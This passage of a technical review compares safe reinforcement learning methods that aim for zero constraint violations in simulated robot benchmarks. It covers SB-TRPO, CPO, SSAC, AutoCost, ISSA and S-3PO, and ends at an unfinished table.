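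Better tuning has limited benefit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) identifies the usual multiplier update as integral control, which responds to accumulated past error and therefore tends to oscillate. The paper adds terms that respond to the current cost and its trend. At a limit of zero, however, the accumulated part can still only grow. When Wagner and colleagues ran a version of this method at that limit on Point Goal, its average reward was −2.3 and its cost was still 17. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used a slightly positive limit of 0.1 and found that Lagrangian methods still depended heavily on the multiplier's learning rate.

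### CPO loses the task

CPO has no multiplier that builds up over training, but with a limit of zero, a single unsafe step in a batch puts the average cost over the limit. If the trust region contains no policy with an estimated cost of zero, CPO then makes a recovery update, which ignores reward. With a limit of 25, a batch of 20 episodes can contain 500 unsafe steps without exceeding the limit.

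Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this goes wrong permanently. At the first decision, the agent can go on to a second or give up the reward. At the second, one action is safe and the other incurs cost. The best policy is to go on and then choose the safe action, which earns the full reward at no cost. An untrained agent sometimes makes the wrong second choice, so it can reduce its cost either by choosing better or by reaching the second decision less often. They prove that CPO never increases the probability of going on, so an agent that starts with a 10% chance of doing so can never earn more than 10% of the available reward.

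They also measured the angle between each policy update and the direction that would increase reward fastest. An update at more than 90 degrees reduces reward, at least for small steps. On Car Circle, the angles were mostly around or above 90 degrees for both CPO and C-TRPO, a variant that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. This suggests that both algorithms spent much of their training in recovery.

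### SB-TRPO asks for part of the reduction

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), which Wagner and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised, has no separate recovery phase. Each update must achieve only a fraction β of the cost reduction that is possible within the trust region:

J_c(π_new) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*)

Here π_k is the current policy and c* is the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region. If the current cost is 20, the lowest available is 16 and β is 0.75, the new policy must have a cost of 17 or less. The algorithm chooses the highest-reward policy that meets this limit. With β = 1, it matches CPO except in how it breaks ties. A lower β requires a smaller cost reduction, which can allow the update to improve reward too, so in the two-decision example the agent can learn to choose better without first giving up on the second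 decision.

The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. Under these conditions, expected cost converges to the lowest value achievable in the environment. If β is below 1, reward also converges to the highest value that any lowest-cost policy can achieve.

Expected cost can converge to zero without reaching it. The trust region uses a measure of divergence that becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old one sometimes takes, so an update can make an unsafe action rarer but cannot eliminate it. If the initial policy gives every action some probability, and some sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state, expected cost is still positive after any finite number of updates.

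With a neural network, SB-TRPO has to approximate its update. It calculates one step that increases estimated reward as much as the trust region allows and another that reduces estimated cost as much as possible. It then mixes the two, giving the cost step the smallest weight μ that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture must achieve 75% of the cost step's reduction, or 1.5, which requires μ = (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2), or about 0.83.

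A second theorem states that a small enough step along this mixture reduces cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, and does not reduce reward provided that the cost step does not itself reduce reward. Both results assume exact gradients, but SB-TRPO estimates its gradients from a batch. If the batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero, μ is zero, and SB-TRPO takes the pure reward step. The algorithm checks whether the step increases estimated cost, but the check uses the same batch, which contains no cost. SB-TRPO solves CPO's recovery problem, but it still has no cost signal when a batch contains no violations.

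### The comparison at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other learners, each with a cost limit of zero, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the navigation tasks at level 2. They trained each method with five seeds, for 20 million steps per seed. The reported figures are averages over the last 50 episodes of training, which are too few to establish that violations are very rare.

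Safety probability alone would favour an agent that does nothing, so Wagner and colleagues also report the "safe reward":

safe reward = (R₁·s₁ + R₂·s₂ + … + R_N·s_N)/N

R_i is the total reward of episode i, and s_i is 1 if the episode had no unsafe step and 0 otherwise. An agent scores well only if it does the task and stays safe in the same episode. Each cell in the table gives the safety probability, then the safe reward.

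| Learner | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.66 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 / 7.5 | 0.47 / 1.3 | 0.45 / 1.2 | 0.58 / 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 / 11 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 72 |
| CPO | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.82 / −0.73 | 1.0 / 880 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.88 / −2.2 | 0.89 / −1.9 | 1.0 / 4.2 |
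| CUP | 0.75 / 7.1 | 0.15 / 0.95 | 0.15 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 1,000 |

SB-TRPO does very well on Car Circle, but on the two Goal tasks about one episode in three contains an unsafe step. Its average cost is 18 on both Goal tasks, so it would meet the usual limit of 25. On Point Goal, that cost implies an average of about 56 unsafe steps per episode among the episodes that contain any.

C-TRPO has the highest safety probability on Point Goal, 0.88, but its reward is negative because the task subtracts reward when the robot moves away from the goal. In videos of Car Goal, CPO and C-TRPO avoided the task area, and in Swimmer Velocity they sometimes moved backwards or stayed in place. Even so, at least 11% of their episodes on the Goal tasks had an unsafe step.

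Safe reward has its own faults. CUP, which corrects each update to bring estimated cost back within the limit, scores 0.95 on Point Goal because it gets high rewards in its few safe episodes, even though 85% of its episodes are unsafe. An episode with a collision scores no worse than one in which the robot stands still. When rewards are negative, a collision even improves the score, because a robot that drives away from the goal gets a negative score if it stays safe and zero if it hits something. Readers therefore need to consider safe reward and safety probability together. Wagner and colleagues highlight a method's safe reward only if its safety probability is at least 0.5, which is a lenient threshold for a paper about hard constraints.

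A cost limit of zero can work on an easy task. On Hopper Velocity, standard CPO with that limit has a recorded cost of 0.0 with no spread, and its reward is slightly higher than SB-TRPO's. SB-TRPO's safety probability on this task is printed as 1.0, but its average cost is 0.00028, so some violations occurred. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so at most 0.028% of the episodes behind that average were unsafe, which is few enough for the probability to round to 1.0. The average is also too small to come from 50 episodes for each of five seeds, because one unsafe step in 250 episodes would give 0.004. The table must therefore involve more averaging than the paper describes.

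The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO because Wagner and colleagues chose β = 0.75 after a light search on benchmark tasks, while the other learners kept their software library's default settings. The choice matters because β trades safety for reward almost linearly. The way the algorithm estimates gradients also affects this trade-off. At the same β, a variant with a learned critic (a network that predicts future returns) raised the safe reward on Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 but lowered the safety probability from 0.68 to 0.51.

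### A limit of 15, and other recent tests

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older learners with a cost limit of 15. On easy tasks, the learners incurred as much cost as the limit allowed. CPO's safety probability on Swimmer Velocity fell from 0.99 to 0.001, so the robot broke the speed limit in nearly every episode. On Car Circle it fell from 0.99 to 0.54, although safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

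On Point Goal, by contrast, C-TRPO's safety probability fell to 0.66 with a limit of 15, and its safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, reached 0.71 and 1.0. SB-TRPO's small lead, at 0.68 and 1.6, is within the spread between seeds. Much of SB-TRPO's advantage on this task therefore comes from running the other methods at a limit that stops them from learning to reach goals. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. These estimates support their objection to a single standard limit, but also show that zero is much harder to reach on some tasks than on others.

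Other papers from 2026 include few direct comparisons of methods at a cost limit of zero. *SGPC* (2026) describes limits of 15 and 5 as its tighter tests. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, includes a task that limits the power the hands use. CPO and CUP both finished above the strictest limit, 4.32, after 5 million steps with three seeds, and CPO also played less accurately under strict limits. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compares one method that has a cost threshold of zero with others that have a limit of 25, so differences in cost partly reflect the different targets.

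*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) requires safety at every step instead of limiting total cost. The paper reports that its method had the lowest cost of all those compared on two Safety Gymnasium velocity tasks, with competitive reward. The lowest cost is not necessarily zero, and the paper acknowledges that the constraint is hard only in the formulation, because the algorithm learns its estimates of danger from data.

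### Does a zero-cost policy exist?

Even a perfect learner cannot reach zero violations if the environment makes some of them unavoidable. In the Goal tasks, the hazards and vases do not move by themselves, so a robot that starts clear of them and stays still should incur no cost, much like the robots that barely moved on DoggoGoal2. It is much less clear whether any policy can reach goals in every layout without an unsafe step.

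*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) gives an exact criterion for when a policy can avoid every violation in episodes of fixed length. The method works backwards from the last step, marking the unsafe states and then every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. A violation-free policy exists only if the starting state is unmarked. Some marked states look harmless, such as that of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle, an example from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The vehicle has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

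*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that an environment may have starting states that no policy can keep safe. If one start in a thousand is of this kind and an unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have an expected cost below 0.001. Li and colleagues point out that such starts make the strict problem unsolvable, so from those states their method tries to minimise the worst violation instead. *FAITH* (2026) uses the same formulation.

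*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) comes closest to checking this directly. The researchers built their own version of the task with a Point robot, a goal and hazards, divided its states and actions into small intervals, and tried every action in each state. Very few of the states that the agent encountered lacked a safe action. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a safe action always exists, and the result comes from a custom environment. The test also counted a state as lacking a safe action when no action could lower a particular danger score, which is not quite the same as a violation being unavoidable.

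Moving objects make the question harder, because standing still may no longer be safe. None of the seven tasks in the SB-TRPO comparison has moving hazards, so those results provide no evidence about this case.

Coarse sensors can also prevent an agent from following a safe policy. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the CarGoal environment as partially observable. Two situations that produce the same sensor readings may require opposite turns, but a policy that relies only on those readings must treat them alike. Working backwards from the full state could therefore find a safe policy that no agent with these sensors could follow. Ma and colleagues assume that the observations contain everything needed, including the speed of nearby vehicles, and do not address other cases.

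The form of the policy can also keep the probability of a violation above zero. Wagner and colleagues use policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with the same spread in every state, so the robot moves as randomly beside a hazard as in open space. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of actions, so if the robot can drive into a hazard, the policy has some chance, however small, of making it do so. Always taking the mean action would remove this source of violations, but the mean action can itself be unsafe. Li and colleagues note that when an obstacle can be passed on either side, a policy with a single-peaked distribution may average the two routes and steer between them.

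Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations on hard tasks partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, because every method they tested failed to reach zero on those tasks. Every method would also fail if zero were unattainable in those environments. The paper does not calculate the lowest achievable cost for Point Goal or Car Goal, and its theorem guarantees convergence only to that cost, which may be above zero.

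## Methods that report zero violations after training

The standard learners receive a cost only once the robot is inside a hazard or touching an obstacle. An alternative is to penalise the learner earlier, for states and actions that tend to lead to a violation. Near misses then produce a signal too, so the learner can keep correcting its policy after violations have stopped. Two papers, from 2021 and 2023, report that this reduced violations to zero by the end of training. In the 2021 paper the researchers wrote the penalty themselves as a formula, and in the 2023 paper a search program found it. Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

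### A safety index built from distance and closing speed

The 2021 method is Safe Set Actor-Critic (SSAC), by Ma and colleagues. It relies on a safety index φ, a function of the state that is high near danger. For one obstacle, the index is

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest safe distance and ḋ the rate at which the distance is changing. When the robot approaches the obstacle, ḋ is negative, so the last term raises the index. The designer chooses the positive constants σ, n and k, which are 0.04, 2 and 1 in the paper's experiments.

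Suppose the smallest safe distance is 0.3. A stationary robot has an index of zero at a distance of 0.36, which leaves a small margin. At a distance of 0.6, the robot counts as safe if it is closing at a speed of 0.1 (an index of −0.13), but as dangerous if it is closing at 0.4 (an index of 0.17).

The index includes a speed term because the robot's controls set forces, so an index based on distance alone may stay low until it is too late to brake. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general method, which is to add successive rates of change until one responds directly to the controls. To prevent the system from overshooting the original boundary, the weights k₁, k₂, … must make all roots of 1 + k₁s + k₂s² + … = 0 negative real numbers. With a single speed term, any positive k satisfies this condition.

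SSAC requires every action to satisfy

φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one and η the minimum fall per step. If the index is above η, it has to fall by at least η. Otherwise it has to end the step at or below zero. A robot that starts at a safe distance with an index of zero or less, and always meets this condition, never enters the unsafe region.

Ma and colleagues define η as positive but list it as 0 in their experimental settings. At that value, the condition requires only that a positive index not rise, so it protects a robot that starts out safe but doesn't require one in danger to recover.

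### Learning how the index changes

To check an action in advance, the agent needs to know the index at the next step, which would normally require the robot's equations of motion. SSAC instead trains a network to predict

q(s, a) = φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0)

for each state s and action a. A positive value means that the action breaks the condition. After each step, the agent has measured the distance and its rate of change both before and after the action, so it can calculate the true value and correct the prediction. The training resembles that of a network that predicts future cost, but with a discount factor of zero, so that only the next step counts.

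Here, "model-free" means that the agent needs no equations of motion. The designer still has to know which distances matter and write the index, and the sensors have to supply the measurements.

Another network gives each state its own multiplier λ(s), and the policy learns to maximise expected reward minus λ(s)·q(s, a). This multiplier can decrease after rising, unlike the one in an ordinary Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero, because q is negative whenever the robot meets the condition by a margin.

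### SSAC in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues tested SSAC with the Point robot on four Safety Gym tasks that differed in obstacle type and size. They compared it with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, each with a cost limit of zero. They ran each method with five seeds, and each plotted point covers the last 20 episodes from every seed, or about 100 episodes in total.

SSAC's cost settled at zero on all four tasks, while the other three methods still had small costs. It also earned less reward, which the paper attributes partly to other methods driving straight across hazards. A version of PPO with a safety filter earned about as much as SSAC but learned more slowly.

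The comparison may have put the older methods at a disadvantage. The settings list a batch size of 2,048 for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. If that refers to steps, each batch covers only about two episodes and will often contain no violation to learn from. But batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2023 paper used 30,000 steps per update and CPO still failed to reach zero.

SSAC violated constraints during training. Ma and colleagues say they cannot guarantee zero violations during training, and they list the violations in the initial stage as a limitation. They suggest training the network on how the index changes before the agent acts in the real world.

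### The driving test

In the second experiment, a simulated car turned left across a junction modelled on a real one. It had to follow a set path and avoid random traffic generated by the SUMO traffic simulator. After training in simulation, Ma and colleagues moved the policy to a real onboard computer for autonomous vehicles and fed it simulated observations. This "hardware-in-the-loop" test shows that the policy can run on that computer, but it did not involve a physical car.

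The cost rate at the end of training was still about 0.5%, or roughly one unsafe step per full-length episode of 200 steps. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the SUMO simulator, whose vehicles sometimes ran into the car after it had stopped, and say that adjusting the simulator's caution setting did not help. They may well be right, but they do not report how many of the remaining costs came from such collisions, some of which could have happened because the car stopped in a bad place. In the abstract, they nevertheless claim zero violation in all environments.

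The results from the controller are mostly illustrations. In two selected episodes SSAC avoids an oncoming vehicle, and in another CPO hits it. A plot shows the safety index for four random episodes according to the text, but three according to the caption. Ma and colleagues also added four levels of sensor noise, up to a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in the position of other vehicles. The largest value of q stayed at zero, meaning that the car still met the index condition. They do not report the number of episodes in the noise test or a collision rate for the controller.

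### What SSAC's guarantee assumes

The proof that a policy satisfying the index condition causes no violations assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that every starting state offers at least one action that meets the condition. In Safety Gym, Ma and colleagues chose the constants with a rule from earlier work that is meant to ensure that such an action exists. The SUMO collisions cast doubt on the second assumption in the driving task, since a car that other vehicles can hit while it is stationary may not always have a safe action.

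Under a separate theorem, training converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy and set of multipliers. This result holds in the limit of endless training, so it does not certify the network that a finite run produces. According to the paper's text, it also requires the multiplier to learn much more slowly than the policy. In the experiments, the multiplier was updated a quarter as often as the policy, but by the end of training its learning rate was five times the policy's, so overall it was learning slightly faster.

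The choice of constants also affects results in practice. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, by most of the same researchers, tested several indices in Safety Gym over five seeds. An index based only on distance did worst. An index with SSAC's formula and σ set to 0.3 failed to reach zero violations with obstacles of size 0.30. Only the method that adjusted σ, n and k during training reached zero violations in every environment.

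A larger σ makes the index more cautious. If the smallest safe distance is also 0.3, a stationary robot's index becomes positive at a distance of 0.62, compared with 0.36 under SSAC's setting. But a stricter condition can be harder to satisfy and may leave some states with no permitted action, so a more cautious index does not necessarily produce a safer policy. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes SSAC's need for a perfect index as a weakness that the adjustable version removes.

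### Negative limits, dense costs and safety margins

Before searching for a cost function, He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tried simpler ways of making CPO and PPO-Lagrangian more cautious. Both methods brought average cost down to about 0.5 with a cost limit of 0.5, but neither reached zero with a limit of zero. The table shows the results of changing the limit or the cost function in Safety Gym. The last two rows are for the cost function found by the search.

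| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit of −0.1 | Near zero, large loss of reward | No better than a limit of zero |
| Cost limit of −1.0 | Zero, large loss of reward | No better than a limit of zero |
| Cost for moving closer to the nearest obstacle | Zero, poor reward | Near zero, satisfactory reward |
| The same, with a negative cost for moving away | Not zero | Not zero |
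| Fixed cost of 1 for each step closer | Zero, very low reward | Near zero, very low reward |
| Safety margin of three times the size | Zero, lower reward than the searched cost | Zero, lower reward than the searched cost |
| Searched cost added to the original | Zero | Zero |
| Searched cost alone | Not zero | Not zero |

No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO keeps making recovery updates. PPO-Lagrangian raises its multiplier whether the limit is zero or slightly negative, which may be why lowering the limit made so little difference.

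A dense cost gives the learner information at many more steps, but its exact form matters. If moving away from an obstacle has a negative cost, the undiscounted total is the distance to the nearest obstacle at the start of the episode minus the distance at the end, so a robot could drive through a hazard and out again at no net cost. Counting only movement towards an obstacle prevents this, but it also penalises a robot for approaching an obstacle that it has plenty of room to pass.

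The threefold margin is the most important control because it reached zero violations without any search. The searched cost also reached zero, and He and colleagues found that it gave much better reward. They argue that a margin takes effort to tune and requires knowledge of obstacle sizes and distances. The search's advantage over a hand-set margin is therefore in reward and convenience.

### The AutoCost search

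AutoCost searches for an "intrinsic" cost to add to the environment's own cost. A neural network with one hidden layer of four units and 41 parameters in total calculates the intrinsic cost from eight lidar readings of hazards or pillars.

The search starts with 50 random candidates. For each one, AutoCost trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent on a task where the Point robot must reach goals and avoid hazards. It ranks the candidates by the environment's own cost, averaged over the two trained agents, and keeps the best five. If more than five reach zero violations, it keeps the five with the highest reward. It then adds random noise to the survivors or rescales them to produce the next generation.

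No candidate in the first generation reached zero violations, but a growing number did in later generations. The final choice was the zero-violation candidate with the highest reward. The search took 54.1 hours. If each generation needed two rounds of training at the 3.8 hours listed for one run, that is about seven generations and 350 candidates. Picking the best of so many candidates by their measured results inflates the winner's score on the search task, so the tests on other tasks are stronger evidence.

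The network's output passes through a sigmoid, which keeps it strictly between 0 and 1. The combined cost is therefore positive in every state, and no policy can reduce it to the limit of zero. He and colleagues report that neither learner reached that limit, even though the environment's own cost fell to zero. The searched cost resembles a negative limit in this respect, but it varies with the robot's position. A map of its values shows that it penalises the area around a hazard.

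This penalty does not depend on speed. A robot moving quickly towards a hazard and one moving slowly past it get the same intrinsic cost if their lidar readings match, whereas SSAC's index would distinguish them. A penalty strict enough for the fast robot may be needlessly strict for the slow one.

### Transfer to other tasks and robots

He and colleagues then used the winning function, unchanged, on three new tasks with the Point robot. These replaced the hazards with pillars, the goal task with box-pushing, or both. Over five seeds, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian quickly settled at zero violations with the function but not without it. They also earned less reward with it.

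He and colleagues also returned to the original goal-and-hazard task with the Car and Doggo robots. With the added cost, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations on Car, but only PPO-Lagrangian did on the four-legged Doggo. CPO earned no meaningful reward on Doggo with or without the added cost. They conclude that their cost function helps only where the underlying learner can already learn something useful.

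These tests are evidence of transfer, since the search never used the new tasks or robots. However, all the tasks and robots come from Safety Gym, and the function receives the same kind of lidar input in each test. He and colleagues acknowledge that the function depends on the suite's features and that other learners may need a more cautious one. They propose rerunning the search for each new setting, which requires training many unsafe agents there first.

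### How strong the two zeros are

Both papers rely mainly on average cost curves from five seeds. A single unsafe step in 100 episodes raises the average by 0.01, which is too little to see on a plot scaled for much larger costs. For their Safety Gym tests, neither paper reports the safety probability or a large separate evaluation of the finished policies.

It is also unclear what AutoCost's cost curves measure in the hazard tasks. The main text describes the usual cost, which indicates only whether a state is unsafe. The appendix instead defines the cost as max(0, R − d), where R is the hazard's radius and d is the distance to the hazard, so the cost depends on how far inside the hazard the robot is. By that formula, ten steps at a depth of 0.01 have a total cost of 0.1, compared with 10 if every unsafe step counts as 1. The average cost could then be close to zero even if the robot sometimes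 made shallow crossings into hazards.

Later comparisons have not settled whether either method reaches zero on harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other learners at a limit of zero, but did not include SSAC or AutoCost. On the two box-pushing tasks, the highest safety probabilities were 0.84 with Point and 0.93 with Car, both from methods with negative reward. SB-TRPO scored 0.79 and 0.71. These were level 2 tasks, so the scores do not contradict AutoCost's results on its own layouts, but they show that zero violations on one version of a task cannot be assumed to hold on another.

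The loss of reward in both papers matters because a robot that moves less has fewer chances to hit anything. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) shows this on a racing task, where no policy completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 evaluation episodes from 20 training runs. Across six versions of the learner, average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.978, so a lower cost largely reflected less movement. SSAC and AutoCost did learn their main tasks, but neither paper reports violations per unit of distance or per goal reached.

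### Newer methods with early warnings

SSAC depends on multiplier networks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks make training oscillate severely. Raising the penalty for a dangerous state can also raise it for safe states nearby, and the network can lose penalties that are still needed as the policy changes and visits different states. Shengbo Eben Li co-wrote both this paper and the SSAC paper.

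Its remedy adds a penalty based on the square of the violation, which responds immediately, and trains the multiplier network towards the target

max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)

where ρ is a positive weight and F(s) is zero or less only if the policy stays safe forever from state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, any policy on which the process settles is safe and optimal. Their first example of F is discounted future cost. This is never negative, so with it the target could never fall below the current multiplier, just as in an ordinary Lagrangian method with a limit of zero. They also mention functions based on reachability, which can be negative in safe states. They claim better safety and reward than earlier methods, which is a weaker claim than zero violations.

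Li and colleagues replace the one-step index with an estimate of the worst violation along the robot's whole future path. If the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe, and the policy only chooses actions that lead to other such states, the robot stays safe at every later step. The learned version only approximates this rule.

Other papers add a signal but do not aim for zero violations. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) adds a reward for safe behaviour when the policy approaches the constraint boundary. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic cost, as AutoCost does, but bases it on a memory of high-cost regions, so the agent must visit them before it can receive a warning. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*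 (2025) uses a cost limit of 25 and reports that its trained policy frequently violates the constraint in Safety Gymnasium. *SGPC* reports costs that generally stay below the limit after convergence, but its default limit is also 25.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations on a Goal task and a Circle task in Safety Gymnasium. It plots the cumulative number of violations, which is stronger evidence than an average cost curve because later safe episodes cannot lower the total. However, the result is for the policy combined with a safety filter that checks actions using simulated rollouts. When the filter used a learned estimate of danger instead, some violations remained.

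## Methods that report zero violations during training

SSAC needed violations to learn how its safety index changes, and the AutoCost search trained many unsafe agents before it found a good cost function. These violations are harmless in simulation but could do real harm on a physical robot, so some researchers aim for zero violations from the first training step. That claim is much harder to support, because an agent that knows nothing about a danger can avoid it only by luck.

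Every method that reports zero violations during training relies on knowledge that someone supplies beforehand. This may be a safe starting policy, a simulator that predicts the result of an action, a formula that measures danger, or a record of earlier behaviour. Several methods need more than one of these, and a method can violate constraints if any of those it uses is wrong.

### Why one observation is not enough

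Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a precise version of this point. (This is a different Ray from the Safety Gym researcher.) They consider a system whose state x changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the action, f describes how the state drifts by itself, and g describes how actions push it. The designer also supplies a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge.

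Suppose g and h are known but f is not, and the controller has observed only the current state, which lies on the edge of the safe region. For any action u, the drift could be f(x) = −∇h(x) − g(x)u, where ∇h(x) is the direction in which h rises fastest. This drift cancels the action's effect and carries the state straight out of the safe region. A single observation cannot rule out such a drift, so no controller can guarantee safety from that observation alone, even when the effect of its actions is known exactly.

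A short recent history is enough to make up for not knowing the drift. In one dimension, if the state was moving at speed v under the previous action u_last, a new action u changes the speed to v + g·(u − u_last). This works because v already includes the drift.

In the paper's first simulation, the system is ẋ = 1.5x + u, the safe region runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the state starts at 0.1999. The ordinary controller sets u = −x, so the state moves outwards at a speed of about 0.1. Since g is 1, lowering u by more than 0.1 turns the state back. If g were known only to be at least 0.2, lowering u by more than 0.5 would guarantee the same result. The method stayed safe from the start, whereas five rival methods first had to collect enough samples to act safely.

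With more dimensions, the controller requires the directions in which its actions push the state and rough bounds on how strongly they push it. The researchers prove that a state that starts inside the safe region, with a chosen margin, stays there. They place the controller over an ordinary reinforcement learner, and it replaces the learner's action whenever the state reaches the edge. The guarantee doesn't depend on the learner's actions, so it covers all of training.

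The proof assumes continuous time, but the learner acts at fixed intervals, so the guarantee holds only in the limit as those intervals shrink to zero. The correction may also have to be larger than a real motor can deliver. The theorem requires that actions can push the state in every direction, and the learning experiment does not meet this requirement because its simulated vehicle has four state variables and a single steering control.

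In that experiment, the vehicle learned to turn right over 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training ten times. They report that their method was never unsafe, while CPO and a learner without constraints both were. The published settings are hard to reconcile with this result. All state variables start at zero, where the printed barrier function is about −98,500, so the vehicle begins far outside its safe region. The safety threshold of 500 is also above the function's maximum of 200, so no state could satisfy it. These may be misprints, but they prevent a reader from checking the claim of zero violations.

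### A safe starting policy

In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) present CRABS, an algorithm that starts with a safe policy and learns a better one along with a barrier function h. To certify a policy, h must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at least zero, it must remain so after the policy's next action. The policy can then never reach an unsafe state, because h never becomes negative.

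The safe starting policy lets the agent collect its first data without a violation. This policy doesn't have to perform the task well. For example, a robot could simply stand still if nothing moves towards it.

Improving the policy safely is difficult because data from a cautious policy cover few of the states and actions that a better policy would use, and the third condition has to hold for those too. A certificate learned from data is therefore partly a prediction, and an error in it can lead to a violation during training. The approach also leaves part of the problem to whoever supplies the starting policy, which may be easy to write for a pendulum but very hard for a car in traffic.

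### Checking each action in advance

Zhao, He and Liu (2021) introduced the implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. ISSA uses the same kind of safety index as SSAC, based on distance and closing speed, and imposes the same condition on each action. SSAC has to learn which actions meet the condition, but ISSA starts with a one-step predictor that returns the next state s′ = f(s, a) for any state s and action a.

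ISSA works as a safety filter. When the policy proposes an action a, the algorithm predicts the next state and calculates its index φ. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. If not, the algorithm samples other actions and looks for the permitted action a* that is closest to a:

minimise ‖a* − a‖² subject to φ(f(s, a*)) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0)

Like SSAC, ISSA needs no equations of motion. It only needs to query a predictor, which can be a simulator or a neural network. But the predictor must show what an action would do without the agent taking it, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such predictor.

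Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) list the assumptions behind ISSA's guarantee in *Learn With Imagination*. The robot must move in a plane and be able to achieve every acceleration and turning rate within its bounds. The time step must approach zero, and at most one obstacle may be critical at any moment. For their own experiments, they also assume the predictor matches the environment exactly.

### S-3PO and imaginary cost

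A filter that works perfectly can stop the policy from learning to be safe. If ISSA always steers the robot away from hazards, the robot never incurs any cost, and the policy can go on proposing dangerous actions. The robot may drive into a hazard once the filter is removed.

Researchers had already tried penalising the policy whenever a filter corrects its action, either by a fixed amount or in proportion to the size of the correction. Sun and colleagues argue that neither penalty measures how dangerous the proposed action was. For example, a tiny change in steering can turn a collision into a near miss, so a dangerous action may need only a small correction.

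Their method, S-3PO, uses ISSA during training and charges the policy an "imaginary cost" for what the blocked action would have done:

Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*))

If the proposed action would have raised the index to 0.3 and the corrected one brings it to zero, the imaginary cost is 0.3. If the filter doesn't change the action, the cost is zero. The robot gets a signal about danger without entering a hazard. In a test with four hazards, this cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

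S-3PO updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does, but it limits the largest imaginary cost in an episode instead of the total. To calculate this, the algorithm stores the highest value so far and counts only increases above it. Imaginary costs of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3 become 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.3. The limit on the expected maximum is zero. If no update appears to satisfy this limit, the algorithm reduces imaginary cost even if this lowers reward early in training, but not towards the end.

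Sun and colleagues prove that a policy with no imaginary cost is also safe without the filter if it starts from a safe state, because removing a filter that never acts changes nothing. They also prove that training converges to zero imaginary cost in expectation, but leave the step from expected cost to individual episodes for future work. An expectation of exactly zero would be enough, because imaginary cost cannot be negative. But a trained network may only come close to zero, in which case the filter still acts occasionally and the proof no longer applies.

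### What happens when the filter is removed

Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine versions of the Goal task in the GUARD suite, with four types of robot. Most runs lasted 6 million steps, and each result is an average over two seeds. Each step of contact with a pillar adds a cost of 1. For a hazard, the cost is the robot's depth inside it, as in AutoCost's appendix, so shallow violations add very little cost.

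The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training. In "TRPO with ISSA", an ordinary learner ignores cost and the filter corrects its actions.

| Task | TRPO, no filter | TRPO with ISSA | S-3PO with ISSA | S-3PO, filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
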